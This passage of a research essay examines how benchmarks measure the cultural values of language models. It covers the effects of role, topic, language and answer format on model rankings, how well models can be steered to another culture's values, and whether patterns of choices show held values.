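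The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.224, more than a fifth of the scale. Topic matters almost as much, with averages ranging from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for the family. A model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of items. These models would average 0.74 if three-quarters of the items asked for judgements and the rest asked the model to act, and 0.63 if the proportions were reversed.

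The cause of the role effect is unknown. Models may be more cautious when they act themselves, and the cautious action is often the conventional one. They may also tend to approve of what people have already done. If an employee has objected to a plan in front of the whole team, a model with this tendency will approve, and its reply will count as emancipative.

Some of the difference between roles may also come from the dilemmas, because each role has its own set of 56. A model may judge an employee's objection in one situation and give advice about a different one. To isolate the effect of role, researchers would have to rewrite each dilemma for all four roles.

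The same limitation affects the figures for individual models. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's highest and lowest role averages differ by only 0.071, while those of GigaChat 2 Max differ by 0.461. Each average comes from 28 dilemmas. A model that was unaffected by its role and picked the emancipative answer 65 percent of the time would still show a difference of about 0.19, on average, because the dilemmas vary. GigaChat's difference is well above that, but DeepSeek's is below it and so probably reflects chance as well as stability. On the secular axis, DeepSeek's highest and lowest role averages differ by 0.356.

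Mistral Medium 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by less than 0.12 on both axes. If a company tests one of the more variable models as an adviser and then lets it book, buy or hire on its own, the model may act on quite different values.

### How a ranking can hold while scores move

Didenko and colleagues measure the stability of rankings with Kendall's W, which shows how well several rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical. Here are the pole shares of three imaginary models in three roles, with each model's rank in brackets:

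| Model | Acting | Advising | Judging | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 (1) | 0.75 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 3 |
| Green | 0.55 (2) | 0.70 (2) | 0.75 (3) | 7 |
| Blue | 0.45 (3) | 0.55 (3) | 0.80 (2) | 8 |

All three models score at least 0.20 higher when judging than when acting. But Red is always first, and only Green and Blue change places. If there are no ties, the formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

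where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's sum of ranks and the average sum. The average here is 6, so S = 3² + 1² + 2² = 14 and W = 168 / 216 = 0.78. The formula uses only ranks, so adding 0.10 to every score for judging would not change it.

Values of W are not directly comparable when the number of rankings differs. Random rankings have an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four roles but 0.50 for two languages. Researchers can put them on a common scale by converting W to the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

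average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This is about 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. These are the results for GYROval:

| What changes | Axis | W | Average W of random rankings | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Emancipative | 0.740 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Role | Secular | 0.510 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Topic | Emancipative | 0.651 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Topic | Secular | 0.497 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
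| Language | Emancipative | 0.951 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Language | Secular | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | Emancipative | 0.983 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Every W in the table is higher than at least 95 percent of the values that random rankings produce, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the rankings stay similar under all four changes. Doing better than random rankings is a modest standard, though. On the secular axis, the correlation between roles is 0.35, so a model's rank in one role is a poor guide to its rank in another. For example, gpt-oss-120b is 4th in one role and 18th in another.

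Each role and topic has different dilemmas, so the model rankings would not correlate perfectly across roles or topics even if the models were perfectly stable. To find out how high the correlation could be, Didenko and colleagues repeatedly exchanged comparable dilemmas between the roles. On the secular axis, this gave an average correlation of 0.56 for role, and the observed correlation is 62 percent of that. For topic on the same axis, the observed correlation is 95 percent of the attainable value. The low correlation across topics is therefore mostly due to the small number of dilemmas, while the one across roles reflects real changes in the ranking.

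Because the answers always appear in the same order, part of the measured stability may come from a preference for a position, even where W is high. A model that tends to pick the second answer will score higher in every role, topic and language, so it will rank high throughout, which raises W.

### Similar figures, different conclusions

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found a W in the same range but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that no ranking of the models was independent of context. In one experiment, nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in five contexts, four of which specified a format (news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script) and one of which gave no purpose. Classifiers then scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. The models' rankings across the five contexts had an average W of 0.66, ranging from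 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

With five contexts, a W of 0.66 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.58. This is between GYROval's 0.65 and 0.35 for role, so the two results are similar. Didenko and colleagues find that the rankings agree more than random ones would, while Trhlik and colleagues apply a stricter test and find that the rankings do not stay the same.

The models also differed much less in the writing experiment, typically by 0.3 percentage points, compared with a range of almost 29 points in GYROval. Tiny shifts can reorder models with nearly identical results, so a W of 0.66 is more impressive in the writing experiment than it would be in GYROval.

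The main experiments of Trhlik and colleagues are closer to value dilemmas. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between two countries or two outcomes while working on a task. For example, a model might have to decide which of two countries has the more interesting culture for a news article. Each model reasoned briefly about the task before picking A or B, and saw the options in both orders.

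For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effect of context with two smaller changes:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant change in country choices |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5 percent of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature seems to have had no effect. Rewording may have had a small one. A test that varies only the wording and temperature could therefore make a model's preferences look much more stable than they are.

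When the five models chose between 50 outcomes, their broad order of preference was similar across contexts (average correlation 0.96). For example, they preferred saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

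All five models favoured countries of the Global North more when asked the bare question, with no task, than they did on average across the contexts. Most tests of cultural dilemmas, including CCD-Bench, ask bare questions, so their results may not carry over to a model that is drafting a newspaper column about family duties.

### Scales, layouts and ways of replying

The layout of a question can affect the results even when its content stays the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer.

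On a scale from 0 to 1, these layout changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Reversing the scale could therefore change a conclusion about how a model compares with those countries. Khan and colleagues also doubt that prompts can reliably make a model adopt a particular culture's view, but the prompts in these layout tests didn't include the name of a culture.

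A second experiment concerned hiring. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters in pairs of contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Khan and colleagues then varied how the models assessed the letters:

| What changed | Dimensions with a significant change in ratings, out of six |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 |
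| A scale of four, five or six points | 5 |
| The role of hiring manager, career coach or job applicant | 3 |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 3 |

Not all of these changes are trivial. A job applicant and a hiring manager have different interests, and the organisation in the manager's prompt was "focused on improvement and progress". That could easily make a letter with a long-term outlook more attractive, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. The prompt with a request for reasons was also confusing, because its instructions were to reason before rating but its reply template put the rating first.

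The effect sizes are also hard to interpret. To compare two conditions, Khan and colleagues multiply each condition's average rating by its share of the ratings, then take the difference. If one condition has more ratings, the difference can be above zero even when the averages are equal. Their significance tests hold the group sizes constant, so they are a better guide.

Power distance was the most stable dimension. Only the number of points on the scale affected it significantly, and the effect was small. In CCD-Bench, the models seem to avoid advice based on hierarchy, and this preference might be more stable than a lean towards, say, long-term planning, but one experiment with cover letters is limited evidence.

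Letting models reason at length had little effect in GYROval. For the five models that Didenko and colleagues tested with and without long reasoning, 90 to 97 percent of the choices stayed the same. Whether this also holds with ten answers is unknown.

### Allowing a model to be indifferent

A forced choice hides whether a model has a strong preference, a slight one or none. Khan and colleagues showed this by rerunning a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues that asked models to choose between saving lives in different countries. The original results suggested that GPT-4o valued a life in Pakistan more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States.

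In the rerun, GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another. It again favoured some of the 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

The rerun does not prove that GPT-4o valued all lives equally. Developers may have trained it to answer such a sensitive question neutrally, even if it valued some lives more than others. The rerun also tested only one model, and it averaged ratings, whereas the original study estimated exchange rates. Still, the forced choices alone did not show that the model would choose a neutral answer if it could.

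Later work found the same problem in many other models. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the added options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When stating their preferences between values, the models chose one of these options between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. In concrete scenarios, Llama models mostly still picked a side, while versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly all cases.

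Forced choices can nevertheless be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used them to infer how seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, rank religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

A person can choose consistently between two options without caring which they get. For example, someone who doesn't care which of two mugs they get may still take the blue one every time. A researcher who recorded only the choices could predict them perfectly but would overestimate how much the colour mattered.

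In CCD-Bench, different preferences could produce the same selection share. A model that picks Nordic answers 20.2 percent of the time might lean slightly towards them across all dilemmas. Or it might be indifferent in 60 percent of the dilemmas and choose at random there, which contributes 6 percentage points, and pick the Nordic answer in 35.5 percent of the rest. Researchers could tell these two cases apart if models could answer "several of these are equally good".

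A small test suggests that models would use such an option. Didenko and colleagues note that when Wang and colleagues let GPT-4 answer six CDEval questions in its own words, five of the replies were balanced.

### English, Russian and other languages

Didenko and colleagues tested 11 of their 20 models on the same dilemmas in English and Russian. In Russian, ten of the 11 scored as more emancipative and seven as more secular. The average change, ignoring direction, was only 0.029 on the emancipative axis and 0.036 on the secular axis. The largest change was an increase of 0.071 for DeepSeek V3.2.

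No single model's change was significant, but ten of the 11 models moved in the same direction, which would happen about once in 85 cases if each had moved at random. However, all the models received the same translation, so a few emancipative answers that happen to sound more natural in Russian could have moved them all. The shared direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models hold different values in Russian.

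Russian models did not change more than the others. Two Yandex models changed by no more than 0.02 on either axis, and the four largest changes came from two Chinese and two Russian models.

Didenko and colleagues found much larger language effects in their earlier study, from 2025. They used five languages to ask six models short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, and changing the language often affected a model's answers more than switching models did. They now think the short questions were the main reason, because a language's associations have less influence on the answer when the question describes a situation.

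That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, value dimensions and languages. To test it, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of question in the same languages.

CCD-Bench is available only in English, which Rahman and Salam consider a notable limitation. English prompts could favour Anglo-American values, and the paper cites a study in which GPT-4 reasoned more independently in English and more interdependently in Chinese. English alone can't easily explain why models chose Nordic answers so much more often than Anglo ones. But the small differences between English and Russian results don't show that the Nordic lead would be the same in Arabic or Korean.

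Translating CCD-Bench would also be harder than translating GYROval, because each dilemma has ten answers and a phrase such as "respect for elders" may sound stiff in one language and ordinary in another. If models chose different answers in different languages, researchers would need bilingual readers to judge whether the language or the translation caused the difference.

### Which results are at risk

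A condition threatens the ranking of models only if it affects some models more than others. Role does this most clearly, and a fixed order may do it too, since some models prefer the first answer and others the second. The evidence so far looks like this:

| Condition | Effect on levels | Effect on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Potentially several points in a two-answer test with a fixed order; small in CCD-Bench | Could be substantial if the order is fixed |
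| Role | Up to 0.22 in GYROval | Large in the middle, small at the extremes |
| Topic | Up to 0.21 in GYROval | Moderate |
| Option to be indifferent | Probably large | Unknown, but models use it to very different degrees |
| Language | About 0.03 between English and Russian | Small |
| Temperature | None detected | Very small |

The main result of CCD-Bench is a ranking of cultural clusters within each model. The Nordic cluster leads across topics. Rahman and Salam balanced the order of the options with a Latin square, so a favourable position does not explain this lead, but they did not vary the role, language or wording of the prompt.

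GYROval's largest gap is also that it didn't test the effect of wording, since every model received the same prompt template. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which changing the template considerably changed how models ranked on ten of 25 ability tests (W below 0.55). Nobody knows whether cultural dilemmas are more or less sensitive to the template than ability tests are.

A modest experiment could measure these effects. Researchers could take 200 dilemmas from CCD-Bench and present each with its options in two orders, in two languages and two wordings, with and without an option to be indifferent. That makes 3,200 prompts per model, fewer than half of the 6,750 that most models answered in GYROval.

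## Whether models can choose by another culture's values when asked

A model that picks Nordic answers by default may still be able, when asked, to choose as people in Cairo or Seoul would. Steerability is how reliably a model's choices shift to match a culture or value named in the prompt.

Suppose two models both recommend marking pupils individually in 90 percent of school dilemmas. When the prompt asks for answers that put the group first, one recommends marks for the whole class 95 percent of the time and the other only 30 percent. Only the first, more steerable model would be much use to a school that prefers shared marks, and only if someone tells it about that preference.

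Researchers measure steerability by giving a model the same dilemma with different accompanying information. They may name no culture, name a country or a value, or show the model some of a person's earlier choices and ask what that person would choose next.

When a prompt asks a model to choose by a particular culture's values, researchers can check whether the choice is correct, which they can't do for a default choice. For example, if the prompt asks for the answer most Indonesians would pick, they can compare the model's answer with a survey of Indonesians. Researchers could adapt CCD-Bench for this kind of test by naming a cultural cluster in the prompt, but its labels would be an unreliable standard, because a model that rejected one of o3's "Nordic" answers might reflect Nordic people's values more accurately than o3 did.

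### Answering as an Indonesian

In Pancasila-Dilemmas, Supryadi and colleagues compared the plain prompt, which names no values, with one that told the model to act as an Indonesian citizen who practises Pancasila and to choose the answer that best reflects its values. These are the match scores for four of the models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Indonesian role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
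| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.501 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.473 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.425 | 0.504 |

Of the 20 models the researchers accessed through online services, 17 matched Indonesians slightly less often with the role than without it. None except Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by more than 0.017.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models are hard to steer. Both prompts are in Indonesian and describe events from Indonesian news, so the models may already have assumed an Indonesian context. The role prompt also asks which answer best reflects an official ideology, whereas the respondents chose what they would do. A mayor might think that Pancasila favours negotiating with street vendors and still clear the pavement. Supryadi and colleagues suggest instead that many models understand Pancasila poorly, so mentioning it confuses them.

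A score can also stay stable while many answers change, if about as many move towards the respondents' choices as away from them. A useful control would be to ask the models to answer as Swedes. If their answers then matched those of Indonesians just as well, asking them to answer as Indonesians would be adding little to the match.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score with the plain prompt, which makes it look like the exception, may have a technical cause. Its match score and its majority score were both about 15 percent lower than with the role. Both would fall by that much if about 15 percent of its replies contained no usable letter and scored zero. Supryadi and colleagues cut replies off after eight tokens (words or parts of words), which makes missing letters more likely. A model that preferred less popular answers would probably lose more on the majority score. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had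 nearly the same match score with the plain prompt (0.426) but a majority score of 0.581, compared with Gemini's 0.604.

### Naming a country, describing it or giving examples

A country's name gives a model very little information about what people there value. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) therefore compared three prompts on 300 two-answer dilemmas. The first named no country, the second described the model as a person living in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, and the third added a profile based on that country's answers to the World Values Survey. The study tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma and measured each model's distance from the country on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

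The profile consistently worked better than the name alone, especially for India and Vietnam. Neither prompt, however, brought Llama significantly closer to the countries' positions. Dang and colleagues interpret the profile's advantage as a sign that the models already had the relevant cultural information. But the profile and the countries' positions came from the same survey, so a model could do better just by applying the answers in the prompt to the dilemmas.

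The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, to push the models' choices along one axis of the map. Combined with the profile, this adjustment brought the models significantly closer to the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country. But the adjustment alone also moved the models along the other axis, 0.72 to 0.81 times as far as along the intended one. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (0.47), but the unintended movement still makes it hard to imitate a country such as the United States, which is strongly self-expressive but fairly traditional.

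Khan and colleagues were more pessimistic about prompting. They asked the models from their layout tests to answer the same 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. One prompt gave instructions for taking a cultural perspective. For the other, software searched for the most effective set of examples, using half of the questions and people's answers to them. The researchers then compared two distances:

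ratio = average distance between models and countries / average distance between countries

The ratio was 6.14 with the instructions and 1.94 with the optimised examples. The answers of people from another country were therefore a better guide to a country's answers than those of a model prompted to imitate it. Khan and colleagues describe the models' answers as erratic and unlike human answers, but accept that steering may work in particular circumstances.

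The ratio of 1.94 is less bad than it sounds if, as seems likely, each country's answers are averages. The standard deviation between countries is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two countries typically differ by about 0.114 × √2, or 0.16. A ratio of 1.94 then puts the models about 0.31 from a country's average. If 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent of a country's people choose the four options on a question, one of these people is typically 0.30 from the average, so a model could score this badly even if it gave the same answers as a real citizen.

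By the same calculation, a ratio of 6.14 would put the models 0.99 from the average, almost the full length of the scale. That is hard to believe and may mean that some answers were on a reversed scale.

Examples help some models much more than others. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) added worked examples for each country to the prompt. Agreement with the expected cultural pattern rose by 0.426 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 0.407 for DeepSeek R1, but not at all for GPT-4o.

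In one task in *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a model saw up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. Across many such tasks, models trained to follow instructions were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven.

On the survey task, accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1 to 40.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B, but the trained version was far too overconfident. It typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of less than 2 percent, compared with about 22 percent for the base model. This makes it a poor guide to people whose values differ from its predictions.

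### Following a character's values

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow an individual's values, without mentioning any culture. It collects 345 dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, with 11 descriptions of a character's values for each, or 3,795 descriptions in total. In one dilemma, a bank teller has paid a customer $900 too much and will lose her job if a colleague reports the loss. The model has to predict whether "Character A" would accept taking the money back from the customer's account, which depends on whether A cares more about protecting colleagues or about the customer's consent.

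Models did well when the character had a clear priority. GPT-5, from 2025, was right 95.4 percent of the time even when the character also cared about the other value. It was right only 24.1 percent of the time when the character valued both equally, so that the correct answer was "ambiguous". When a character first favoured one value and later came to value both equally, GPT-5 identified the earlier view 97.5 percent of the time but the later one only 59.9 percent of the time. A model asked to answer as a particular person may therefore present that person as more decided than they are.

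Lee and colleagues also measured how far a description moves a model from its default. For a conflict between safety and self-esteem, they used a scale on which 0 means always choosing safety and 1 means always choosing self-esteem:

steerability towards safety = (default − steered) / default

If a model's default is 0.6 and a description of a safety-minded character moves it to 0.15, its steerability is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Models were harder to steer towards a value when they preferred the opposing one by default. The correlation was only −0.243 overall. It was stronger for Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547), but not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

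The steerability score depends heavily on a model's default. Suppose two models have defaults of 0.8 and 0.2, and both end up at 0.1 after reading the description. Their steerability scores are 0.88 and 0.5, even though both now choose safety equally often. This makes any relationship between default and steerability harder to interpret.

Models usually followed the character's values better when asked what the character would accept than when told to answer as the character. Many cultural tests tell a model that it is a person from a certain country, so they may underestimate how well it can represent that culture's values.

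### How training can weaken steering

Training a model to prefer some replies could make the rejected views harder to produce even on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with CDEval's two-answer questions. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose answers that reflect one end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism, and then asked them to answer according to each end in turn. They tested the models on questions not used in training and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both requests.

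They also measured recognition by asking the model which answer expressed a given value. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained end by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows requests for both ends | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both ends | 76% | 11% | 94% |

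The 50 percent is an average over models trained towards opposite ends, so it doesn't mean that Llama had no preferences at the start. Steerability fell quickly, reaching 27 percent after 48 training steps, each on a single question. The last column shows that a model can have both a strong default and good steerability. After the extra training, the model still preferred the trained end by default but could choose the other on request.

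Dierking and colleagues suggest that the model could mostly no longer tell which answer fitted the request, and was seldom just refusing to follow it. But before training, Llama followed both requests on at least 12 percent of the questions without passing the recognition test, so a model can be steered without passing it. The recognition and steering prompts also had similar wording, which may have helped the extra training carry over.

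The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated replies from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested view. Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 when the requested view was the one that training had opposed. It could still argue for that view, even though it almost never picked the matching answer from a list. Forced-choice questions can therefore understate a model's ability to represent another culture.

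Developers don't normally train models to take one side of every value conflict, and Dierking and colleagues say their experiment does not describe models in use. But the training data didn't have to be unanimous to shift the default. When 75 percent of the artificial preferences favoured one end, the strongest training made Llama choose that end 93 percent of the time, about as often as when all of them did.

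### Training a model for each country

Agarwal and colleagues trained models to better reflect the values of a particular country. For PLURAL, they used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a request for advice, a reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. They then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

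The test used 900 open-ended dilemmas about GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward merit. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 7. Compared with the original Llama's replies, the trained models' replies had scores that were closer on average to a country's GLOBE scores, by 15.7 percent for Japan and up to 27.7 percent for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the distance by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Even giving the model the country's GLOBE scores often didn't help, perhaps because a high score on power distance, for example, doesn't determine what to recommend about bonuses.

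The training examples came from a different survey with different questions, so the models had learned something that carried over to new dilemmas. The survey answers also seem to have mattered. In a separate comparison for India, examples based on survey answers reduced the distance by 18.1 percent, while the same number of examples based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0 percent.

However, the trained models varied only about 18 percent as much as the countries do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five models shared. Suppose India scores 5 on a dimension, Japan 4 and the original model 2. If training moves both countries' models to 3.5, each gets closer to its target, although the two models are identical.

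Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies from the trained and original models. They judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country 66 percent of the time. The figure was 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

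This training changes a model's default and does not make it more steerable. A version trained for India may give more typically Indian advice without being told to, but be no better at answering as a Brazilian would.

### An accurate average or a stereotype

A model that changes its choices when the prompt names a country may only be moving towards a stereotype. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested this with emotions by assigning four models 110 nationalities. One model responded to an event with anger when playing an American and with sadness when playing a Zambian. The models' answers changed with the nationality, but they exaggerated cultural norms and often failed to match people's reported emotions, especially negative ones.

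Even a model that knows the most common answer can misrepresent a country if it gives that answer for everyone who lives there.

Asking local people whether an answer is typical only partly solves the problem, because they know the stereotypes about their own country and may judge a stereotyped answer to be typical. Researchers could also ask them what they would choose themselves.

Imitating a culture's values accurately may also be undesirable. Agarwal and colleagues kept survey answers that favoured men for jobs, and their training examples defend that view. Yet their models hardly moved towards the target countries on gender egalitarianism, perhaps because earlier safety training discouraged such replies. If so, a low steerability score here would partly reflect the developer's deliberate choice.

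A stricter test would describe to the model several people from the same country, such as a retired farmer and a young engineer, and list a few of each person's earlier choices. If real people like them disagree about, say, whether to consult their parents before taking a job abroad, but the model gives the same answer for all of them, it is relying too much on the country's name.

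## What a pattern of choices shows about a model's values

Suppose a manager asks a model whether the team should start work at eight instead of nine. The model picks "Discuss it with everyone, and change the time only if the team agrees" from a list of answers. In CCD-Bench, an answer like this might carry the Nordic label. A model could pick Nordic answers more often than any others without holding Nordic values.

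To hold a value, in the sense that matters here, is to favour whatever serves that value across many situations, and to do so because it serves the value. This describes behaviour and doesn't imply that a model feels or believes anything. It is still a much stronger claim than a count of choices, because four things have to be true:

1. The model picks the answers for the value they express, not for their position, wording or quality.
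2. It does the same with new questions from other writers.
3. It favours the same value when it writes its own advice or carries out a task.
4. The label is right, so that what the chosen answers share really is Nordic.

The first three steps could hold without the fourth. A model might recommend team discussions everywhere and consult the staff when it draws up a rota itself without being especially Nordic, since managers in many countries consult their teams. The uncertainty also accumulates. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 41 percent chance.

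### Whether choices follow the content of the answers

Option order explains little of the Nordic lead, but o3 may have written better advice for that cluster. The best evidence that choices depend on what the answers say comes from STONIC, in which Chetvergov and colleagues measured the same models' preferences in several ways. The 5,144 situations include 3,000 conflicts about the use of AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Of the 35 configurations, 20 are models trained to follow instructions and 15 are base models. Each configuration had four tasks:

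- rate each listed answer on its own, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me";
- choose between two listed answers, in both orders;
- write a short answer without seeing the list;
- choose between its own written answer and each listed one.

If a model's preferences depend on content, it should usually choose the answer it rated higher. For each pair, the researchers gave the model 1 if it chose the higher-rated answer, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each collection, averaged the results across the four collections and subtracted 0.5, the score expected by chance.

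Ratings predicted choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. In these ten, models chose the higher-rated answer a median of about 73 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. The rates ranged from 67 percent for A-vibe to 86 percent for Qwen3.6 27B.

The other seven configurations' ratings also predicted their choices in all four collections, but each configuration failed at least one of the requirements that the researchers had set in advance, such as giving valid replies to at least 80 percent of the items in each collection. Several fell far short of 80 percent, including Mistral 7B, which gave valid ratings only 69 percent of the time. The remaining 18 configurations, mostly base models, gave too few usable replies to calculate a result.

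If a model rates answers one at a time and later chooses the one it rated higher from a pair, the answer's position in the pair can't explain the match. Something in the answer itself must matter, but it need not be a value. A clear and practical answer would also get a high rating and then win the comparison.

### What goes wrong with questionnaires

On a questionnaire, a habit of responding can easily look like a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Good questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

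On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers separate the trait from the habit as follows:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

F is the average answer to statements that indicate the trait, and R is the average answer to statements that indicate its opposite. A person with F = 5 and R = 1 has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model with F = 4 and R = 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire contained only statements that indicate the trait, this model would score 4 and appear anxious.

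On the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five models answered every statement with the same number. The most capable models had less bias, but still more than people did.

Didenko and colleagues also note that, in this work, models' answers looked very consistent on tests whose statements all pointed the same way, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of agreement between items) of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced tests, alpha fell to around zero or below, so the apparent consistency came almost entirely from the habit.

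None of the 29 tests concerned cultural values, and CCD-Bench has no scale on which a model could agree with everything. All 17 models also share the Nordic lead, whereas differences between models are what Meyer and colleagues explain. Their findings are a greater problem for GYROval's ranking, because a habit of picking the second option would usually count as a secular or emancipative choice. Didenko and colleagues could not apply the same correction, because their answer pairs do not consist of a statement and its opposite.

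### From one set of questions to another

Nordic answers lead in all seven of CCD-Bench's domains, so they would very probably lead again in another 2,000 questions made the same way. Repeating the benchmark like this would be a weak test, because the new set would share any quirks in how GPT-4 writes questions and o3 writes answers. GYROval is a stronger test because it has different writers and a different framework, and it found a broadly similar lean towards self-expression and away from obedience.

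A model's preference can recur on one subject without extending to others. For example, a model may consistently choose to let a team decide its own hours but show no consistent preference about how carefully to plan a holiday. Calling that model "Nordic" implies a prediction about both, because the label refers to a profile of nine GLOBE scores.

Khan and colleagues tested how well some value dimensions predict others. They divided 65 countries among five models and had each model answer Hofstede's survey as people from its 13 countries would. They sorted the countries into groups with similar scores on all six dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller selection of dimensions. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical.

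With only one or two dimensions, the groupings were close to chance for both the models' answers and real survey data. Knowing a country's power distance score therefore doesn't reveal much about which countries it resembles overall. The index rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, but a grouping based on five dimensions is bound to resemble one based on the same five plus a sixth.

The models in this experiment were imitating countries, so the results don't directly show how the models' default choices relate to each other. The human result matters more for CCD-Bench. If one or two dimensions aren't enough to place a real country culturally, they aren't enough to place a model whose choices mostly show a preference for consultation.

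The setting may matter as well as the subject. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues had 21 models, all now very old, hold short conversations about chess, grammar, history, a joke or a poem before answering a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. For the most stable model, a version of Mixtral, the order of the ten values after one conversation correlated at 0.84 with the order after another. The correlation was 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version. A conversation about chess should not affect how much anyone values tradition. Every model trained to follow instructions was more stable than its base version, so current assistants may well do better.

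### What models write and do

For the manager, what matters is the advice a model writes when nobody supplies a list. To compare free answers with ratings and choices, Chetvergov and colleagues used other language models to identify Schwartz's values in the texts. They ranked the ten values for each model and each task, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed:

| Tasks compared | Median rank correlation |
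|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| A standard values questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

With only ten values to rank, a correlation for a single model has to exceed about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A typical model's ratings and choices correlate more strongly than that, but neither correlates that strongly with its free text.

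Ratings and choices also look more alike because both concern the same listed answers. If the scoring software wrongly links one of those answers to security, the error affects both rankings in the same way. Free answers are new texts on which the software makes different errors, so their ranking doesn't share this source of agreement.

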